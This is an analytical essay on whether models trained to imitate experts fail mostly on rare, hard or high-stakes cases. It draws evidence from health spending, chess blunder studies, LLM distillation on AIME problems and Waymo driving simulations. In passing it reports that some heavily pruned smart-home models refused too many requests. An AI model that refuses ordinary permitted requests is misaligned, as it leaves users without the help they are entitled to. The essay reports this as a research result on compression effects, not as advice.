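Health spending is very concentrated. Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell (2025), in *Concentration of Healthcare Expenditures and Selected Characteristics of People with High Expenses*, ranked people in the United States by the cost of their care in 2022. The top 1% accounted for 21.7% of all spending, the top 5% for 49.7% and the bottom half for 2.8%. The share of the top 1% stayed between 20.7% and 24.2% from 2018 to 2022. KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026) found that the top 5% accounted for nearly half of spending in 2023. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 matches the share of the top 1% but gives the top 5% only 37%. A log-normal distribution with σ = 1.6 fits better, with shares of 23% for the top 1% and 48% for the top 5%.

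The top 5% of patients cost $67,321 each on average, about 19 times the average for everyone else. If spending measured stakes and these patients were the hard cases, the imitator with 96% agreement would agree with the expert only about 70% of the time when cases are weighted by stakes.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Spending measures the cost of treatment rather than the harm a mistake would do, and it adds up a whole year of decisions about one person. The most commonly treated condition among the top 5% was high blood pressure, and three-quarters of the adults in this group had at least two chronic conditions from a list that includes diabetes and heart disease. Many of them are probably expensive to treat because they have several illnesses, not because their doctors find the decisions hard.

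Compensation for medical mistakes is closer to what "stakes" means here. According to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), England settled 13,329 negligence claims in 2024–25, almost half of them without damages. Claims of £1 million or more made up 2% of claims, but damages on them made up 68% of the total cost. On average, each cost more than 100 times as much as a smaller claim. The largest typically involve brain injuries to babies during maternity care. When claims for cerebral palsy or brain damage ended in damages, compensation averaged £11.2 million.

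Suppose these 2% were the hard cases, and an imitator agreed with its expert on 99% of the others and 40% of these. Its agreement rate would be 98%, but its stake-weighted agreement would be 59%. So it is plausible that the stakes are 100 times higher in hard cases than in easy ones, at least for a hospital. But most patient safety incidents never lead to a claim. The size of a payment also reflects the care a patient will need, and a very costly mistake may have been easy to avoid.

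### Hard, rare and high-stakes cases

Difficulty and stakes can both be heavy-tailed without coinciding. If they are independent, the hardest 5% of cases hold only 5% of the stakes on average, however heavy the tails are. If both are log-normal, with a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, the hardest share p of cases holds

Φ(ρσ − z)

of the stakes, where σ describes the spread of stakes and z has the same meaning as before. With σ = 1.6, as for health spending, the hardest 5% of cases hold 48% of the stakes if ρ is 1, 20% if it is 0.5, and less than 1% if it is −0.5. The second premise therefore needs a fairly strong link between difficulty and stakes, as well as a heavy tail.

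A case can be rare, hard or high-stakes without being either of the other two. A patient born on 29 February is rare, but no harder to treat than anyone else and in no more danger. A difficult position in a friendly game of chess is hard, but such positions are common and little depends on them. A heart attack with textbook symptoms has very high stakes, but emergency doctors see many of them and know what to do.

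Emergency medicine has many high-stakes cases that doctors usually get right. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examined patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who were admitted to hospital with one of ten dangerous conditions. It estimated that 3.2% had experienced a potential diagnostic error in the previous nine days. These patients were more likely to die within 30 days than the others. The error rate was 5% or less for eight of the conditions but higher for meningitis and for spinal abscess, an infection next to the spinal cord. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates of 2.2% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses. Error rates measure difficulty only indirectly, because doctors may get a case right only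 after a lot of work. But a gap this wide suggests that, although both conditions can kill, a spinal abscess is much harder to recognise than a heart attack.

### Near ties and hidden answers

The main objection to the second premise is that many hard cases may be close calls with low stakes, such as a doctor's choice between two treatments that work about equally well. If most hard cases were like this, the covariance between stakes and disagreement could be negative.

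Chess provides some evidence for the objection. Researchers can use Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to score the two best moves in a position and calculate the difference between the scores, Δ. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) distinguishes quiet phases of a game, where Δ stays small, from volatile ones, where finding the best move can be critical. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) found that players at every level choose the best move more often when Δ is above average. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) models each player as having a threshold for Δ, below which they cannot tell which move is better. Beginners can miss a difference worth a whole pawn, while experts notice smaller ones. Players therefore often do little damage when they miss the best move.

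A simple model of noisy choice shows where the damage comes from instead. Suppose that a player chooses the worse of two moves with probability

1/(1 + e^(Δ/s)),

where a larger s means poorer judgment. The probability is 50% at an exact tie and falls as the gap grows. The expected loss is Δ times this probability. It is zero at a tie, peaks when Δ is about 1.3 times s (where the player errs 22% of the time), and then falls towards zero again. Near ties cause the most errors, but medium-sized gaps cause the most harm per decision.

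The model fails when the right answer is valuable but very hard to find, because players can then go wrong often even though Δ is large. *Statistical analysis of chess games* gives an example in which Stockfish rated one quiet-looking pawn move more than three-quarters of a pawn better than another, for no immediately visible reason. A medical equivalent is a spinal abscess that looks like ordinary back pain. The argument is about cases like these, where difficulty does not lower the stakes.

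It is less clear how much of experts' time goes into near ties. *Six of one, half dozen of the other*, a study of how people choose between equal and unequal options, notes that some models of decision-making predict long deliberation when options are equal, while in others random noise soon breaks the tie. That study did not measure decision times, but Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) did, in over 12 million online games, for *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. Players thought longer in positions where further thought was more beneficial, and stronger players showed this tendency more. Since nobody gains by thinking longer about an exact tie, this is evidence that, at least in chess, the positions that take experts the most time are not mostly near ties.

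### Human chess errors against perfect play

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided the problem of near ties by counting a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They identified blunders with a *tablebase*, which gives the result under perfect play for every chess position with at most six pieces on the board. Choosing one winning move over another was never an error, even if a chess program would rate the other much higher. After leaving out lost positions, in which no move can make the result worse, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

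They measured the difficulty of a position by its *blunder potential*, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also the chance that a player moving at random would blunder, so it does not depend on how well any person or imitator plays. The actual blunder rate rose steeply with β and roughly followed the formula

β / (c − (c − 1)β),

which assumes that players are c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for amateurs and c ≈ 100 for top players. By this formula, raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the blunder rate from about 3% to 37.5% for amateurs and from 0.4% to 8% for top players.

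The researchers then tried to predict blunders in 600,000 amateur decisions, half of which were blunders. Predictions based on blunder potential alone were right 73% of the time. Those based on the two players' ratings were right 55% of the time, and those based on the time left on the clock 53%, barely better than guessing. Neither ratings nor time improved the predictions once the model had full information about the position's difficulty. People could also judge difficulty by eye to some extent. In an online quiz, 720 participants looked at pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' model.

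Errors in these endgames are therefore concentrated in difficult positions, even though every error changes the result. The first two premises have less support here. Every blunder loses either half a point or a full point, so the stakes hardly vary. Positions with only one sound move were also among the most common, though in some of them that move is obvious, such as the only way to recapture a piece. Because the stakes are so even, a player's plain average would be a fair summary of how they play endgames.

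The study also partly supports defining hard cases by the time they take. Players blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, even among decisions made in exactly the same position, apparently because they took longer when they did not know what to do. But difficulty varies between players. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

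## Why would an imitator do worse on hard cases in particular?

The fact that chess players blunder mainly in difficult positions doesn't show that a machine trained to copy an expert will fail in the same places. Researchers have several explanations for why it might, and these lead to different predictions. Some imply that a larger model or more data would solve the problem, while another attributes it partly to the expert.

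### A better average with worse results on the hardest classes

In *Teacher's pet*, an early systematic study of the problem, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. They then used distillation, training a student network of the same design to imitate the first. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the correct labels alone. The distilled network's average accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its accuracy on its ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. If all classes are equally common, ten of them make up 1% of cases, so this loss lowered the average by less than 0.03 points.

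Distillation lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by between 0.4 and 3.8 points in all six combinations of network sizes tested. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image collections with only 10 and 100 classes, it improved accuracy even on the worst class. The "worst" classes are those on which each network made the most errors, so an expert might find them easy. The study compares two ways of training a network and does not report how often the student agreed with its teacher.

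### Averaging the loss over cases

A model that is too small to fit every case can lower its average loss most by fitting the common ones. Suppose that a very simple model has one adjustable number, x. The right value is 0 for easy cases and 1 for hard ones, and the loss is the squared distance from the right value. If a share h of cases is hard, the average loss is

(1 − h) × x² + h × (1 − x)².

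Setting the derivative to zero gives x = h. If 5% of cases are hard, training settles on x = 0.05, where the loss is 0.0025 on an easy case and 0.9025 on a hard one. If developers gave each hard case 100 times the weight of an easy one, x would rise to 0.84, the hard cases' share of all stakes in the earlier example.

A model with a second adjustable number, reserved for hard cases, could fit both kinds of case perfectly. If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink as imitators get larger. Lukasik and colleagues found some support for this. When teacher and student had the same design, the loss on the ten worst classes was 0.4 points for the largest network, 2.6 for the middle one and 3.8 for the smallest.

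This explanation also predicts that reweighting the training examples will do little for a model that can already fit them all. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues make this point about very large networks in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022). If a network can reach zero loss on every training example, it does so however the examples are weighted.

The student's size can't be the whole explanation, though. Stanton and colleagues found that students' predictions could differ greatly from their teachers' even when the students were large enough to match the teachers perfectly.

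Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts, can have a similar bias towards easy cases. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a small language model tries each mathematics problem several times, for example eight. If all eight answers are wrong, the problem has no effect on the next update to the model. This happens 94% of the time for a problem that the model solves in 2 of 256 attempts, but only 2% of the time for one that it solves in 100 of 256. Easier problems therefore determine most of the changes to the model, and these changes can reduce its already small chance of solving the hard ones.

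### Few hard examples to learn from

Even a model large enough to fit every case can't learn from examples it never sees. Hard cases are as scarce in ordinary training data as in a random audit, and the few that appear may have little in common. If this explanation is right, adding hard examples should help even if the model stays the same size, which is the idea behind retraining self-driving cars on hard scenes.

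Lukasik and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity by removing images from CIFAR-100 until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation had raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points with the full dataset, but lowered it by 1.5 points with the reduced one. When they reduced CIFAR-10 in the same way, distillation still raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points, because a class can be rare and still have enough examples for a network to learn it.

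An imitator needs far more examples to learn to solve some problems than others. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, into four tiers by how well several language models did on them. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on varying numbers of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

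| Solutions used in training | Accuracy on medium problems | Accuracy on hard problems | Accuracy on extremely hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 28% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 94% | 49% | 0% |

A similar model that other developers trained on about a million solutions reached 65% on the hard problems. Choosing 1,000 training problems for their similarity to the test problems raised the score by only about five points, less than using 2,000 random problems did.

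Leaving the hardest problems out of training may even make a model worse at hard problems. Kim and colleagues discarded every training problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts, then trained the model on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 60% to 68%. But of the 18 test problems that it had originally solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, it no longer solved 7 at all. Chance alone would explain two or three of these.

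DeepSeek had distilled another copy of the same model from 800,000 of R1's responses. That copy improved at every level of difficulty and stopped solving only 2 of the 18 problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation helps with the hardest problems only when it adds new knowledge. But DeepSeek's copy was also trained on far more data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether new knowledge or the amount of data made the difference.

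### Search and long thought

More data did not help with the extremely hard AIME problems. An expert may solve such problems through search or long thought that a model with less compute can't do. For example, a network that copies a chess program may choose a move with one fixed calculation instead of a search. In an easy position, the search often confirms the obvious move, so the network loses little by skipping it. If this explanation is right, the gap between imitator and expert should widen as cases require more thought, and narrow if the imitator gets more time or better tools.

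Sun and colleagues compared R1 with a 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs:

| Tier | Problems | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 92.5% | 98.8% | 6.3 |
| Hard | 12 | 50.0% | 78.1% | 28.1 |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0% | 9.4% | 9.4 |
| All | 30 | 64.2% | 78.8% | 14.6 |

The 12 hard problems account for about three-quarters of the overall gap. The gap is smaller on the extremely hard problems because the teacher usually fails too. The student's and teacher's accuracies on the hard problems differ by 28 points, so they must have given different answers on at least 28% of attempts and agreed on at most 72%.

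Thirty problems is a small sample. Sun and colleagues also set the difficulty tiers using the scores of models, some of them closely related to this student, so "hard" partly means "hard for models like the student".

The weaker models seem to have failed one hard problem because they couldn't reliably do a single demanding calculation. The problem is to find a distance inside a tetrahedron, which requires the tetrahedron's volume. When tested on the volume alone, two students trained on about 1,000 solutions each were right in 0% and 25% of attempts, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size with much more training, was right every time. All three always got the other two steps right. Failures can also come from small errors that build up over many steps.

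Tools and repeated attempts helped, as this explanation predicts. A model that could use tools such as Python was right in 25% of its attempts at the extremely hard problems, compared with 9.4% for R1. Another student, trained on 1,000 geometry solutions, could often find the right answer but not reliably. It solved 90% of the 30 problems at least once in 32 attempts, while R1 solved the same share in eight attempts.

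A stronger expert is not always a better teacher for a small model. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a powerful teacher's reasoning may have too many steps and subtleties for a small student to absorb. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, a 1.5-billion-parameter student did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though a 14-billion-parameter teacher was available.

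### What compression removes

Developers can also make a model cheaper by *quantization*, which stores its numbers at lower precision. The compressed model then serves as an imitator of the original. Since the developers don't train it again on the task, a shortage of hard training examples can't explain any new failures. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, compressed several models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the researchers reduced their weights and intermediate results from 16 bits to 4:

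| Parameters | Primary-school problems (GSM8K) | Mixed problems (MATH-500) | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.6 | 11.8 | 20.0 |
| 14 billion | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| 32 billion | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The losses were largest on the hardest problems and for the smallest model. At 8 bits, the best methods lost less than one point on average. But difficulty did not fully predict the losses. At 4 bits, the largest model lost nothing on LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which it scored only 55%, but lost 6 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its loss on the AIME set was also only five problems out of 120.

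*Pruning*, another form of compression, removes parts of a network. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four language models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, then trained them further. Accuracy fell on specifics, such as the right device or setting, before it fell on the general kind of action. Some of the more heavily pruned models also refused too many requests. In models that use all their parameters for every word, light pruning did little harm, but performance fell sharply beyond a certain point, which a developer who tested only light pruning could easily miss.

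### Shortcuts that work on ordinary cases

An imitator can also learn a *shortcut*, a simple rule that usually gives the expert's answer for a different reason. If the shortcut and the expert's method give the same answers on every training case, they have the same loss, and the training data can't show which is right. More data of the same kind won't help, but examples on which the two methods disagree might.

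Researchers study this with Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so the background usually gives the answer. In *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher trained to do well on every combination of bird and background. They distilled it into a smaller student twice, once by the ordinary method and once with extra weight on the combinations where the student was doing badly.

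| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| Student, extra weight on weak groups | 86.6% | 81.7% |

The averages are adjusted because the training and test photographs contain the four combinations in different proportions. The ordinary student scored more than four points higher than its teacher on the adjusted average, but almost nine points lower on the worst combination.

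Cases like a duck on a lawn are rare rather than hard, since a bird expert needs no extra time to recognise the duck. But an imitator that relies on the usual cues can also fail on hard cases, when those cues mislead. A model that has learned to treat back pain as harmless will agree with doctors about most patients but miss the one with a spinal abscess.

### Errors that come from the teacher

Lukasik and colleagues trace part of the harm from distillation to the teacher's own mistakes. They measured a network's *margin*, the probability it gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any wrong one. A negative margin means the network prefers a wrong answer. They sorted the classes of the reduced CIFAR-100 dataset into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's average margin was negative in five groups, and the student was generally even less accurate than the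 teacher in those five. The student had picked up the teacher's misplaced confidence and made additional errors.

A student that copies a mistake still agrees with its teacher, so only the errors it adds lower the agreement rate. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can get closer to its teacher without getting better at the task. This matters most when the teacher is itself an imitator. Suppose a company trains a large model on doctors' decisions and then distils it into a small one. If the company checks the small model only against the large one, it will miss every error they share.

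Students can also inherit a teacher's habits. One extremely hard AIME problem is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones were. The simplest approach is to count the cases by number of blue corners, but R1 kept trying a more complicated method. Sun and colleagues trained students on R1's solutions from different branches of mathematics, then had another language model compare the students' solutions to medium problems with R1's. It rated about half of them as almost identical in strategy and the rest as mostly similar.

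To limit the damage, Lukasik and colleagues give the teacher less influence on classes where it is unreliable and rely more on the correct labels. Wang and colleagues train for the worst class directly. Their method repeatedly measures the student's loss on each class, using separate examples, and multiplies the weight of each class by

exp(γ × loss on that class),

where γ controls the size of the adjustment. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The classes with the highest losses thus count for more in the next round. Developers can also choose a number α between 0 and 1 and minimise a mixture of two aims:

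(1 − α) × average loss over classes + α × loss on the worst class.

Some of the resulting students did better on the worst class than their teachers. But improving the worst group can lower the average. In the Waterbirds experiment, giving weak groups extra weight raised accuracy on the worst combination by 3.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 8.6. On a weighted average of these two accuracies, the reweighted student would score higher only if the worst combination made up more than 70% of the score. Vilouras and colleagues' method also requires someone to label the groups in advance.

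### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

A shortage of hard examples matters less if a model can learn the necessary skill from easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. They gave language models either easy or hard examples and then tested both versions on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide:

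(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy without examples).

For the main model, Llama 2 70B, the result was usually between 70% and 100%. In one test on university-level science questions, school questions for eight- and nine-year-olds still provided 57% of the benefit, and questions for thirteen-year-olds provided 74%. Easy examples can be the better choice in practice because hard ones cost more to label and their labels contain more errors.

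A model can score high on this measure and still do worse on hard questions than on easy ones. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, its score is 80%, but it still gets about four in ten wrong. Hase and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, by every measure of difficulty they used.

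They also used very few examples, only ten in many tests. They think these examples draw out knowledge the model already has from training on large amounts of text. If so, the result is encouraging for imitators built on large language models, but we can infer little from it about a small network trained only on an expert's decisions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less carry-over. They measured difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions. Their statistical model, which also has uses in educational testing, gives the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β as

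1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They divided each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models did worse than they had without training. Some groups were small (one set had only 1,170 questions, or 117 per group), which may explain some of the poor results.

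Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated little with difficulty for language models in most of the sets. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was for the length of answers to mathematics problems. This weakens the argument that an imitator does worse on hard cases in particular. If an imitator's failures are only loosely related to what people find hard, many of them will occur on cases an expert would consider easy. Average agreement is then a better guide to reliability on the hard cases, though not necessarily on the easy ones that matter most.

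### Large gains on hard cases can leave large gaps

Some studies find that distillation helps most with difficult questions. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the percentage gains from distillation or other reasoning training grew with difficulty, and that such training sometimes made models worse at simple tasks. *CataOPD* (2026) tests a newer distillation method on 12 benchmarks and reports larger gains on questions that the student model had rarely or never answered correctly than on questions overall. The student learned to solve far more problems than it lost the ability to solve.

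These studies compare a student with an earlier version of itself, so they don't measure how far it still trails its teacher. Distillation raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student from 1% to 50% on the hard AIME problems, where its teacher, R1, scored 78%. On the easy problems, it raised accuracy from 72% to 100%, the same as R1. Distillation helped more on the hard problems, but the student's whole remaining gap with R1 was in the harder tiers.

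Developers can look for such gaps before training. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) has the teacher and student each try every training problem eight times. It prioritizes problems that the teacher solves more often than the student, and separates those the student never solves from those it sometimes solves. This division is rough, because a student with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

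### Skill and agreement with the expert

A model can also learn from a teacher that is worse than itself, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a small language model label multiple-choice questions. They used a separate network to estimate from the small model's internal activity which labels were correct, then trained larger models on the highest-scoring labels, which tended to be for easier questions. The small model was right 52.6% of the time. The largest model trained on its labels improved from 79.4% to 87.1%, about as much as it did with correct labels (87.0%).

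This student learned the task well without matching its teacher. Given their accuracies, the two could agree on at most 65.5% of the questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, measured whether answers were correct, not whether they matched an expert's.

When a question has only one right answer, an expert and an imitator agree whenever both are right. If each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of cases. If each is right 70% of the time, that minimum drops to 40%. Accuracy therefore guarantees close agreement only where both are right very often, which is least likely on hard cases.

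Better students can agree with their teachers less. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, the correlation between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher was −0.63 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. On another set, GSM8K, performance had almost no correlation with how closely students' written reasoning resembled the teacher's. This matters little to someone who only wants correct answers to arithmetic problems, but it matters more when the expert's judgment is itself the standard, as when a teacher grades an essay or a doctor weighs a patient's wishes. Experiments on easy-to-hard learning provide little evidence about such work, because they need questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems that people can't reliably label.

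## What happens to imitation-trained drivers and chess players as cases get harder?

Driving and chess let researchers test whether imitators do worse on hard cases without asking an expert about each one, because crashes can be observed and chess puzzles have known solutions. Both fields also have measures of difficulty that don't depend on the imitator being tested. Most of the studies count failures rather than disagreements with an expert, so they are better evidence about an imitator's reliability than about its agreement rate.

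### Waymo's difficulty model

Most driving is uneventful. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes a random sample of 10-second recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. In about half of them, Waymo's car was the only road user moving, and in another quarter, the other road users may have been too far away to affect it.

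To find the hard recordings, Bronstein and colleagues reused simulations from Waymo's normal development work, in which engineers test each new planner (the software that decides how the car moves) by letting it drive through recorded scenes. They trained a network on 5,600 scenes in which a planner had caused a collision or near-miss and 80,000 in which it had not. The network takes only the recording, with the road layout and everyone's movements, and outputs a difficulty score between 0 and 1. The simulations came from several planners in several regions, so the score should reflect the scene more than any one planner's weaknesses. Only about 0.5% of scenes score above 0.85.

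The researchers then trained a new planner to imitate recorded driving. It collided, left the road and missed its route more often in scenes with higher difficulty scores, even though the difficulty model had never learned from this planner's mistakes. This supports the third premise, because the researchers had fixed the measure of difficulty before testing the imitator. However, the score measures what is hard for software. A human driver might find some of these scenes easy, and nobody measured how much attention or skill the scenes required.

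Bronstein and colleagues also varied the training data and tested each planner on 20,000 scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving. A planner failed if it collided, left the road or missed the route.

| Training data | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with any failure |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
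| 10% sample, with more and more weight on hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no clear difference, which fits the explanation that imitators lack hard examples rather than examples in general. Training on the hardest 10% alone cut collisions by about 16% compared with training on everything. The paper's headline result, 15% fewer collisions and 14% fewer missed routes, seems to come from the planner that was trained on all kinds of scenes at first and more hard ones later.

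Easy scenes also contain things a driver needs to learn. The planner trained only on hard scenes was no better on easy ones than a planner trained on a random sample, and by some measures it was worse. Another planner, trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, failed in 3.66% of ordinary scenes, more than the planner trained on everything.

### The average and the hardest 1% disagree

Waymo researchers used the same difficulty model to compare different ways of training a driver. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, started with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, which they cut into 10-second segments. They trained four kinds of model:

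- *Behaviour cloning* learns from the recordings alone.
- *MGAIL* is also an imitator, but it practises in a simulator. It learns to drive so that a second network can't tell its driving from the expert's.
- *SAC* uses reinforcement learning and no imitation. It loses reward for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.
- *BC-SAC* combines behaviour cloning with the same reward.

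The table shows how often each model failed after training on all the data. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | All segments | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.35% | 5.14% | 6.72% | 9.74% |
| MGAIL | 2.48% | 3.40% | 4.22% | 7.28% |
| SAC | 6.66% | 4.12% | 4.64% | 5.29% |
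| BC-SAC | 3.35% | 2.64% | 2.88% | 3.72% |

Both imitators failed more often as the segments became harder. Behaviour cloning failed more than twice as often on the hardest 1% as on all segments, and MGAIL almost three times as often. MGAIL did better than BC-SAC on average but failed about twice as often as BC-SAC on the hardest 1%, so someone choosing a driver for difficult situations by the average alone would have picked the wrong model.

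A model that succeeds on 95.65% of segments overall could fail on every one of the hardest 1%, but behaviour cloning still succeeded on about 90% of them.

The reversal between MGAIL and BC-SAC may also have a cause other than difficulty, because Lu and colleagues drew the three hard test sets from one group of recordings and the test set of all segments from another. Within the hard group, BC-SAC failed less often than MGAIL at every level, including the hardest 50%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, BC-SAC would have to fail on about 4.1% of the easier half to reach its overall failure rate of 3.35%, and 4.1% is more than it failed on the hardest 1%. That could be true, since SAC, which also learned from a reward, did worse on all segments than on the hardest ones too. But the two groups of recordings may instead differ in some other way.

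BC-SAC also covered less distance, 95% of what the expert had covered compared with almost 100% for MGAIL. When Lu and colleagues trained both models on only the hardest 10% of segments, BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest 1% fell to 2.59%, but it covered only 88% of the distance. MGAIL's failure rate there fell to 4.21%. The two models' failure rates on all segments moved closer together, to 2.45% and 2.81%, and the remaining difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. Behaviour cloning's failure rate on the hardest 1% fell from 9.74% to 5.79%, which again suggests that a shortage of hard examples had caused many of its failures.

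The simulator may have caused some of the failures, because the other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve for the model. Lu and colleagues classified a sample of 40 failures from each model on hard segments. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, but only 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle ran into the model's car because the model's car had departed from the recording. A real driver might have avoided some of these collisions, so the replay probably made BC-SAC look worse than it was. Bronstein and colleagues tested two of their planners in scenes with at least eight simulated vehicles that could react. Neither planner failed more often than it had in ordinary scenes with replayed traffic.

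### Most failures happen outside the hardest scenes

A high failure rate on rare cases can still add up to few failures. Combining the columns of the previous table gives a rough count of where each model would fail in 10,000 ordinary segments, assuming the two groups of recordings are alike.

| Difficulty | Segments | Behaviour cloning failures | MGAIL failures | BC-SAC failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
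| Hardest 1% | 100 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Next 9% | 900 | 57 | 35 | 25 |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 190 | 128 | 103 |
| Easiest 50% | 5,000 | 178 | 78 | 203 |
| All | 10,000 | 435 | 248 | 335 |

The hardest 1% of cases account for only about 3% of MGAIL's failures and 2% of behaviour cloning's. Fixing all of MGAIL's failures in these cases would lower its overall failure rate only from 2.48% to about 2.41%. If every failure does the same harm, the average is the right thing to minimise, and MGAIL is the better driver.

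BC-SAC avoids about 3.6 of MGAIL's failures in the hardest 1% of segments but adds about 91 elsewhere. It is therefore safer only if a failure in the hardest 1% does more than about 25 times as much harm as one elsewhere (91/3.6). If all failures in the hardest 10% are equally harmful, each needs to do only about 7.5 times as much harm as one elsewhere. The hardest 1% would account for half the harm MGAIL does if a failure there did about 33 times as much harm as one elsewhere.

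These ratios are not absurd, since large negligence claims in England cost on average more than 100 times as much as smaller ones. But neither Waymo study measured crash severity. Lu and colleagues count a scrape against a parked car and a collision with a pedestrian as one failure each. Bronstein and colleagues list the lack of severity data as a limitation of their difficulty model. The studies therefore support the third premise but not the second, that hard cases account for much of what is at stake.

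### Distance from the human's path

Developers often judge a driving model by the distance between its planned path and the path a human took, averaged over time. This measure of agreement can be a poor guide in difficult scenes, where several paths may be safe and a path close to the human's may be unsafe.

Waymo has since released a dataset of such scenes, which *WOD-E2E* sorts into 11 groups, including cyclists losing control, animals or furniture on the road, emergency vehicles, and police directing traffic around roadworks. Human raters score three paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. A model gets the score of the rated path its plan closely follows, a lower score if the plan strays, and 4 points if it is far from all three.

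The dataset's designers then ran the rated paths in a simulator in which other road users could react, and checked which path did best on measures such as collisions, progress and staying on the road. The path ranked best by the usual distance measure was also best in the simulator 51% of the time, compared with 82% for the path the raters scored highest. With three paths to choose from, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Closeness to a human's path is therefore only a weak guide to the quality of a plan in these scenes.

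The comparison shows that agreement on hard cases must be defined carefully. Two good drivers may go around a fallen box on different sides, and a driver may have to leave the road to avoid a crash. Researchers would need to run the same test in ordinary traffic to learn whether the distance measure becomes worse as scenes get harder.

### Turning an ordinary scene into a dangerous one

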